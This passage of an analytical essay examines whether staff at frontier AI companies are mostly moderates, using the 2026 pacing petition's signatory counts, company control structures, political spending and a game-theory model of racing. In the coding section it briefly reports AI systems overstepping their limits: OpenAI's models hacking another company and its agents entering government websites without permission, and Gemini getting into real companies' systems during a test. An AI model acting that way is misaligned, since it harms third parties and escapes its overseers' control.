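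- Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good without proper care, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down.
- Nate Kratzer of Meta expected good outcomes but took the risk of catastrophe seriously.
- David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
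- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building machines smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal".

Jacob Coxon signed too, six weeks before he resigned in alarm. His signature and Hadfield's each add one to the total, so the total can't show how many signatories are moderates and how many are alarmed.

Some people also sign for tactical reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. For someone with that aim, the exact wording matters less than a long list of names from rival companies.

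### From a count to a share

On launch day, akrolsmir's copy of the list had 1,134 signatures, 867 of them named and 267 anonymous. Notebookcheck reported a total of 1,293 as of the morning of 30 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 1,324 as of 2 August.

Of the first signatories, 24% signed anonymously. Outsiders can check a named signature by asking the person, but they have to trust the organisers about an anonymous one. Even in the named group, "Roon" of OpenAI signed with a pseudonym, and said the organisers had preferred it to the real name.

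Whether 1,324 signatures is a large number depends on how many people could have signed. The signatory share is the number of people who signed divided by the number who could have. Andrew Trask, a privacy researcher, calculated it on the evening of the launch, using staff counts from LinkedIn. The first three columns of figures below come from his post, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The last column shows what share of the letter's supporters would have signed it if exactly half of the staff supported it.

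| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatory share | Supporters who signed, if half the staff agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 7% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 4% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 8% |

If the signatories meant what they signed, between 9.8% and 100% of Anthropic's staff supported the statement. A majority there agreed only if at most one in five supporters signed. That is plausible for a petition that circulated briefly among busy people, but it may not be true. For a majority at OpenAI to have agreed, at most one in 15 supporters could have signed.

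Trask's denominators are rough. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, so a company's total can include people who have left and miss those who never joined the site. The numerators come from searching the letter's web page for each company's name, which could count someone twice if the page repeats their employer next to a comment. Double counting probably matters little, since akrolsmir's count from the same day was only slightly lower, at 533, 330 and 191.

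The Google figure has a bigger problem, because its two numbers appear to cover different groups. The 199 signatures came from all over Google, including one from a security executive at Google Cloud. But Google employs well over 100,000 people, so 10,219 must be roughly the staff of its AI division, Google DeepMind. If every signatory worked at DeepMind, its share would be 1.9%, and it would be lower if any worked elsewhere. As a share of all Google staff, the 199 would be less than 0.2%.

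Counting only researchers would raise the share. Suppose that a quarter of Anthropic's staff, or about 1,392 people, were researchers and that only researchers signed. The share would then be

546 / 1,392 ≈ 39%.

This is only an illustration. The quarter is invented, and the second assumption is false, because akrolsmir's list shows that a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic signed. We can't get the correct figure from job titles either, since many signatories gave no title or called themselves "member of technical staff", which can mean a researcher or an engineer. Even if all 546 were researchers, they would be a majority of Anthropic's researchers only if the company had fewer than 1,092 researchers, which is about a fifth of its staff.

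The result also changes if we count only leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Mowshowitz says that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed, and suspects that the organisers focused on senior people. If he is right, the low overall share partly reflects whom they asked.

### What a missing signature can mean

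About 96% of the staff in Trask's calculation had not signed, but that does not make them opponents or a silent moderate majority.

Some presumably disagreed. In The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* summarizes the criticism, including objections an employee might share. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the executives who had signed could simply stop.

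Others had probably not seen the letter, or had not got round to signing it. The total grew by 190 in the five days after launch, so at least 190 people missing from the first list were willing to sign. At OpenAI the number rose from 330 on launch day to 394, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company fired in October. With Trask's denominator, OpenAI's share rises from 3.2% to 3.8%. A few of the late signers may have changed their minds, but most had more likely just heard about the letter or seen that colleagues had signed.

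Some people who support an open letter or petition do not sign it because they worry about their careers, the same worry that keeps staff from speaking in public. Offering anonymity helps, but an employee who fears discovery may not trust the organisers to keep names secret.

Finally, some people may refuse to sign a text because they think it is too weak. *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned in September, six employees told reporters that some AI workers were urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Clyde's comment shows that wanting more did not stop everyone from signing in July, but nobody knows how many others declined because the letter asked for "tools" rather than something stronger.

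### Mild texts and strong texts

Organisers who want more names usually have to ask for less. Mowshowitz, who would have gone further himself, considers the July text about as strong as it could be without losing signatories. He points out that the organisers asked for preparation instead of action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction, which let in people who would have rejected stronger wording.

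This makes it risky to compare the totals of different letters. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 6,000 would support preparing tools and 2,500 would support slowing down now. If one supporter in ten signs each letter, the milder letter gets 600 names and the stronger one 250, so the totals correctly show which demand has more support. But if the second letter's organisers work harder and get one supporter in three to sign, they collect about 830 names, and the less popular demand looks more popular.

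Two open letters from 2023 show how wording affects who signs. In March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, but all three signed the extinction statement, which committed them to no particular action.

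Amodei was worried even though he was absent from the March list, as became clear within two months. He disagreed with the remedy. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that when he called for slower development in September 2026, he explained that he had not thought slowing down made much sense when people proposed it in 2023.

The number of names on the extinction statement is also a poor measure of how many people agreed with it, because its organisers set a bar for whose names they would publish.

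Very broad wording can win support from people who otherwise disagree. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the Asilomar Principles, a list of guidelines from a 2017 conference, had the support of company leaders and of Yann LeCun, who dismisses the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity.

A petition that makes a strong demand can still get a huge number of signatures if anyone may sign it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, almost 40 times as many as signed the milder July letter, whose organisers recruited only from frontier companies. Without knowing how many of the 50,000 work in AI, we can't use the figure to estimate what practitioners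 think.

### When the boss signs first

Employees risk less by signing a petition when their chief executive has already signed it. An Anthropic employee who signed in July was agreeing with Amodei, the chief executive, and the company said it supported the petition. OpenAI endorsed it too. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at either company could reasonably expect that signing would not harm their careers.

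Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The 62 Meta employees on akrolsmir's list therefore had less support from their leaders than signers at Anthropic did, so each of their signatures is probably better evidence of conviction.

The share may have been higher at Anthropic because its staff worry more, felt safer signing, or were more likely to have heard about the petition. The official endorsements can explain only some of the total, because the companies backed the statement after it went live, and about 1,000 people had already signed by the time of the first news reports. But many of those people may have known before the endorsements that their leaders approved.

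Endorsement can also make a signature less sincere. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusts what governments might do with AI. A colleague with the same doubts could have signed without comment because the whole team was signing.

Asking one's own employer to give something up is harder. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter about military uses of AI. The signatories declared their solidarity with Anthropic, which had refused to let the US government use its technology for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the time. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February.

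In July, 521 people from the same two companies were on the launch-day list. The two counts don't show that speed worried these employees more than surveillance and weapons did. The February count was taken early, and those signatories were pressing their own bosses over a government contract, while the July signatories were asking the government for something OpenAI's leaders supported.

The two letters also reflect different attitudes rather than degrees of the same one. Someone who wants more powerful models as soon as possible may still refuse to help build autonomous weapons. Someone else may want to slow AI development but trust the armed forces with existing models. Counting the signatories of both letters together as "concerned staff" would hide these differences.

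### The letter for open models

Four days before the pacing letter, a different coalition published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anyone can download open-weight models, modify them and run them on their own computers. The signatories argued that such models increase competition, give customers more control and help defenders find security flaws. They asked policymakers to pay for shared resources and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They admitted that open weights carry real risks, since nobody can recall a model after its release.

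The letter started with 25 companies, as Fortune (2026) reported, and had more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August, an elevenfold increase in ten days. The pacing letter's total rose by about 17% between its launch and 2 August. This difference in growth is poor evidence of which cause was more popular, because the pacing letter had circulated among employees before publication and most of its supporters had already signed by then.

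The rules for reading a staff petition apply here too, but we can conclude even less about practitioners. The signatories are organisations, so Amazon and a small start-up count as one each. A company's signature shows what the people entitled to sign for it decided, and most of its engineers may never have seen the text. There is also no sensible denominator, because the list mixes model developers with chipmakers, investors, a food delivery company and a music streaming service. Many signatories have a commercial reason to sign, since they would save money if good models were free. Critics see a similar commercial motive on the other side when they say that large AI companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

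Missing names are ambiguous here too. Anthropic did not sign, but in a response published three days after the letter and quoted by Willison, the company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on the large-scale copying of models' abilities.

The Next Web described the two July letters as "opposite instincts", and they are in tension because governments would find it hard to pace AI development if anyone could download a frontier model and keep improving it. In the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety also disputes the claim that open models favour defenders. It argues that an advanced model might help scientists develop a vaccine after someone released a deadly germ, but the vaccine would still take a long time to arrive.

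But someone can consistently support both requests if they want today's models to be open and also want a way to slow the most advanced ones later. OpenAI backed both letters, and Google and Meta signed the open-weights letter while some of their staff signed the other. Treating the two lists as opposing camps, with moderates in between, would therefore count some of the same supporters on both sides.

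Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) maps the rival proposals of July 2026. Apart from the pacing letter, they were all essays by chief executives, except for the open-weights letter, which was a corporate statement. None was a petition by frontier staff against pacing. The lack of such a petition is only weak evidence that few frontier staff opposed pacing, because people content with the status quo have little reason to organise, and opponents at Anthropic or OpenAI would have had to contradict their own leaders.

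### Letters and the moderate majority

Letters are most useful for disproving sweeping claims. The July list includes people who train the models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't true that only outsiders want a way to slow AI down. Hadfield and Kratzer gave measured opinions in the comments under their own names, so moderates inside the companies do sometimes speak, although both were supporting a petition also signed by alarmed colleagues.

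A letter can establish a majority only if more than half of a known group signs it. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned. But as the total approached 90%, anyone who held out risked being almost alone in opposing their colleagues and a chief executive who might soon return. The letter shows that nearly everyone was willing to sign, but not that they all privately agreed.

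Even if most people in AI had signed the July text, that would not have shown that most of them are moderates. If moderates are people who reject both a ban on advanced AI and a complete absence of rules, a signature shows that someone is a moderate only if the text rejects both. People who oppose any government role in the pace of AI would not sign the July text, but someone who wants a permanent ban could sign it as a first step.

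A better test would offer the same employees several statements on one page and let them sign as many as they liked. One statement could ask for tools to slow down later, another for an immediate slowdown, another for a ban and another for no new restrictions. Everyone would have the same chance to see each statement, so differences in outreach could not explain differences between the totals. The organisers would still need to record how many people opened the page and signed nothing.

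## From the number of moderates to their influence

Even if such a test showed that most staff at frontier companies are moderates, those staff might have little say in what their employers train and release. Anyone who claims that moderates steer AI therefore also needs evidence that moderates influence those decisions.

### Measuring influence

The first step in assessing moderates' influence is to choose the decisions that matter. Those that affect the pace of AI include whether to start or stop a large training run, when to release a model, how to divide computing power between making models stronger and making them safer, and which laws to support. Someone with great influence over one of these decisions may have none over another.

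The next step is to find out who makes each decision, which an organisation chart shows only in part. In a 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientist Robert Dahl recorded whose proposals succeeded in particular disputes. The same method works for AI companies. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its own researchers had raised concerns, so staff without formal control can sometimes change a release date. Governments can also change release dates. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and that export controls kept two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks.

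Dahl's critics pointed out that this method misses the options that powerful people keep off the agenda. If nobody at a company dares to propose cancelling the next model, there will be no dispute to record.

The last step is to weight people's opinions by what they control, such as computing power, money or votes. In this invented example, a moderate is someone who rejects both a ban on advanced AI and a complete absence of rules.

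| | Staff | Moderates | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest company | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 60% |
| Second company | 3,000 | 1,800 (60%) | 30% |
| All smaller companies | 5,000 | 4,000 (80%) | 10% |

By headcount, 6,400 of the 10,000 staff are moderates, or 64%. Weighted by computing power, the share is

0.60 × 30% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.10 × 80% = 44%.

The moderates have gone from a clear majority to a minority because they are scarcest where most of the computers are.

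This calculation still overstates the influence of ordinary staff, because it assumes that all employees have an equal say over their company's computers. Suppose instead that only chief executives decide, and that all of them are moderates except the one at the largest company, who is an accelerationist. Moderates then control 40% of the computing power. If the board replaces the accelerationist with a moderate, that figure rises to 100%, while the moderates' share by headcount hardly changes.

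### Who controls the companies

Anthropic described its control structure when it filed to go public in October 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single special share, held through a company owned by seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and all the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to have five independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board.

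Ordinary shareholders have no power on these matters, even though they hold 49.9% of the votes. One way to measure voting power is by how often a voter could change the result, and these shareholders never could, even if they all voted together. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how the special share votes. A founder is therefore decisive whenever the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways they could vote, or 31%.

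There would be 12 founders and trustees, compared with the 5,567 Anthropic staff listed on LinkedIn in July. They don't make every decision, since the trust has no part in daily operations. But if most of the 12 wanted a faster or slower pace than the staff did, they could choose directors who agreed with them.

At OpenAI, control and ownership also differ. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board. Microsoft has leverage beyond its stake. OpenAI told prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*.

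The foundation's control may not be permanent. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, the company might ask state attorneys general to change the agreement behind it.

Control of Meta is simpler, because Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the shareholder votes, according to Webull. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with extra votes. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has superiors who could overrule him.

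Voting rights are a poor measure of suppliers' power over an AI company, because the company can't train a model without chips and data centres. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's strategic partners get minimal voting rights. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

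### Coding a company's position

Once it is clear who decides, the question is what they want. Researchers can work this out by coding, which means sorting evidence into categories under rules they wrote beforehand. For the pace of AI, they might ask whether each piece of evidence is for or against slowing the most advanced systems, or putting binding limits on them, when safety work lags behind. They should look at five kinds of evidence:

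- **Public statements.** Record the date and the speaker, since positions change and executives disagree.
- **Lobbying and consultation responses.** Note which bills the company supported, opposed or tried to amend.
- **Political spending.** Keep the company's money separate from its executives' own.
- **Safety policies.** Check what the company has promised to do and who can waive the promise.
- **Conduct under cost.** Look for times when the company gave up revenue, time or computing power.

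Two people should code the evidence separately and publish how often they agreed. They shouldn't average the five codes, because a company that campaigned for rules in public and paid to defeat them would then look neutral. They should usually give conduct the most weight, but only after checking for other motives.

Here is one attempt for 2026.

| Company | Statements | Lobbying | Political spending | Safety policies | Conduct under cost |
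|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For | For | Against (its president's own money) | For | For |
| Anthropic | For, since September | For | For | For | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | For | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Against a joint slowdown | Unclear | Probably against | Mixed | For |
| Nvidia | Against | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The most evidence comes from OpenAI. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs "absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Two days later its head of global affairs backed mandatory federal safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had not supported before. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety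 measures before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.

OpenAI also accepted delays and extra computing requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in August. The company also put its largest planned run on hold and introduced monitoring that added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training of its most capable models altogether. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow down releases.

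But these steps followed serious failures. OpenAI's models had hacked another company in July, and it later disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using its Astra model. A company gives up less by pausing training if it can use the idle chips to serve customers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, points out that in early September, while Pachocki was hoping that the industry would slow down, OpenAI was describing how AI was speeding up its own research.

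**Anthropic** changed its position within weeks. In August it said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and proposed giving outside evaluators extensive access to frontier models. The company's clearest sacrifice was refusing the Pentagon's terms, but those terms concerned how the armed forces could use its models, not how fast it built them. The weeks when its models were off the market don't count as caution, because the government imposed the withdrawal.

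**Google DeepMind** is hard to classify. Hassabis backed Amodei's call, according to Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*, and the division's head of AI safety signed the July petition for tools to pace AI. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. Google said the model stopped each time it recognised the systems were real, and that this was not misalignment. The admission is useful, but it doesn't show what Google would give up for safety.

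Meta has sometimes acted more cautiously than it talks. In a September post, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also said in the post that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking rivals to wait. If that was the real reason, it was a longer safety delay than either of OpenAI's two training pauses, though holding back a finished model is not the same sacrifice as stopping training. Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself, but outsiders can't check that without Meta's internal figures.

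Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. On 18 September, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* quoted Huang as wanting development to go "as fast as we can". He added that Nvidia would never deliver anything unsafe. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that he had earlier advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. He also favours independent testing, which he compares to a financial audit. Huang therefore opposes an industry-wide slowdown but supports some safeguards, so he could count as a moderate under a broad definition.

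### Political money

The codes for political spending mostly come from two rival funds. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded one of them, Leading the Future, to support candidates who want light regulation. The fund says it supports common-sense rules, but Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that the fund's non-profit arm opposes state regulation and wants Congress to override state AI laws. So while OpenAI was endorsing state bills, its president had helped pay for a campaign against state regulation.

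Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its political committee raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta announced $65 million for two funds of its own to spend on state elections, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Alphabet's committee gives to both parties, which reveals little about the company's position on AI. Nvidia had no committee.

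In the November results reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Public First spent more than $63 million. These results seem to favour Leading the Future, but many of its candidates were in safe seats, where they would have won anyway. In one contested primary in New York, Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

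Winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. A better measure of the funds' influence will be how the people they helped elect vote on AI bills.

The same campaign shows that employees can have influence without votes or shares. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after massive protest from OpenAI's staff. The lost donation equaled almost half of what the fund spent.

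### Do customers, courts and investors punish extremes?

Some people argue that companies have to be moderate, whatever their leaders think, because reckless companies will lose customers, lawsuits or investors. Zuckerberg makes a version of this argument when he says that people won't use AI agents that disobey them and that companies are liable for the harm they cause. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports his argument that demand pushes companies to ensure safety.

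The law can be expensive. The Straits Times reports that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. But Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who raised the issue, and Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes, could defeat any of their proposals. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that founders' extra votes are meant to protect them from this kind of pressure.

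Investors may also punish caution. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against the good of humanity, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value its shares less for that reason. Anthropic warned in its draft filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests.

The evidence on customers also fits the argument poorly. In September OpenAI had more demand than it could serve, despite the hacking incident in July. Customers may still punish failures that hurt them personally, and the July incident did not affect most of them.

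Liability has a further limit, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose that a company worth $1.5 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

1% × $100 trillion = $1 trillion,

but the most the company can expect to lose is

1% × $1.5 trillion = $15 billion.

A company that bears 1.5% of the risk it creates can take a gamble that is profitable for its owners and terrible for everyone else. Fear of lawsuits gives companies a good reason to fix faults that harm many customers a little, but a much weaker reason to avoid a small chance of a vast disaster.

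Researchers could test the argument by comparing sales, share prices and insurance costs before and after safety incidents, at the company responsible and its rivals. If the responsible company loses nothing, customers and investors are not disciplining it.

### How moderates can end up racing

The opposite argument is that competition can produce an extreme pace even when everyone involved is moderate. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, explains how. Suppose two companies each choose whether to go slow or fast. The table gives the value of each result to a company, on an invented scale.

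| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slow | 3 | 1 |
| Company goes fast | 4 | 2 |

Both companies would rather go slow together (3 points each) than race (2 each). But each gains a point by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and end up worse off than if both had gone slow. A penalty of more than one point for going fast would solve this prisoner's dilemma, provided that someone could detect cheating.

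More cautious companies face a different problem. Suppose that going fast alone is worth only 2.5, because the leader also fears an accident. Each company now prefers to go slow if its rival does, so it has to guess what the rival will do. If *q* is the chance that the rival goes slow, going slow is the better choice when

3*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) > 2.5*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above two thirds.

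Trust is harder with more companies. Suppose there are five, and one fast rival is enough to spoil the benefit of going slow. If each of a company's four rivals is 90% likely to go slow, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just under two thirds, so the company goes fast. The others reason the same way, so five moderates can end up racing even if each is fairly sure of the others.

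There is some evidence that real companies think like this. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff, and Siddiqui reports that reaching an agreement with competitors might be difficult.

On the other hand, OpenAI paused alone twice, and Meta says it delayed Muse alone. Competition therefore leaves room for at least short delays, but delays of a few weeks can't show whether it leaves room for a year-long pause. It would help to know whether rivals sped up while OpenAI was paused, and whether OpenAI lost customers or staff to them.

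Executives may also blame competition for a pace they want anyway. One check is whether they support a rule that would also bind their rivals, since anyone trapped in a race should welcome one. OpenAI and Amodei both pass, judging by their stated positions. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules for the few companies at the frontier, and Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown, which suggests that he either doesn't feel trapped or expects Meta to do well in a race. The check is imperfect because a company that is ahead might support a slowdown to keep its lead.

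Both arguments can be partly right. Customers and courts may keep companies careful about everyday faults while competition leads them to neglect risks that everyone shares.

### Who speaks for start-ups

Investors and industry groups often claim to speak for small AI companies, which far outnumber the frontier companies. Since 2024, for example, Andreessen and Horowitz have presented their firm as the defender of "Little Tech". If most start-ups did oppose new rules, that would be evidence about the views of a large group of practitioners that surveys of published authors mostly miss.

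The money behind Leading the Future is poor evidence of this. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. Together, these four people's gifts equal 40% of the $125 million. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, less than a thousandth of that total. Such records show who paid, but they don't measure how many start-up founders agree.

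The companies an investor has funded aren't a fair sample either. Investors choose companies whose plans they like, and a founder who needs more money next year has a reason not to contradict them. Even if all these founders agreed, they would not establish a majority unless the investor had funded more than half of all AI start-ups.

Some of the same people also influence who looks moderate. Johnston found that accounts linked to Leading the Future and to Andreessen and Horowitz's firm were among those portraying support for AI regulation as extremism. Accounts with no known industry ties also posted heavily, so this was not only an industry campaign. A start-up founder who reads such posts may come to think that wanting any rules is a fringe opinion.

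A group that wants to speak for most AI start-ups should publish how many members it has, what share of all AI start-ups they represent, and whether they voted on its position. Better still, it could pay an independent pollster to survey a random sample of founders. The pollster would need to ask separately about rules for all developers and rules for frontier companies alone. OpenAI's proposal would exempt start-ups, and a founder who doesn't want more paperwork might still support requiring it of OpenAI.
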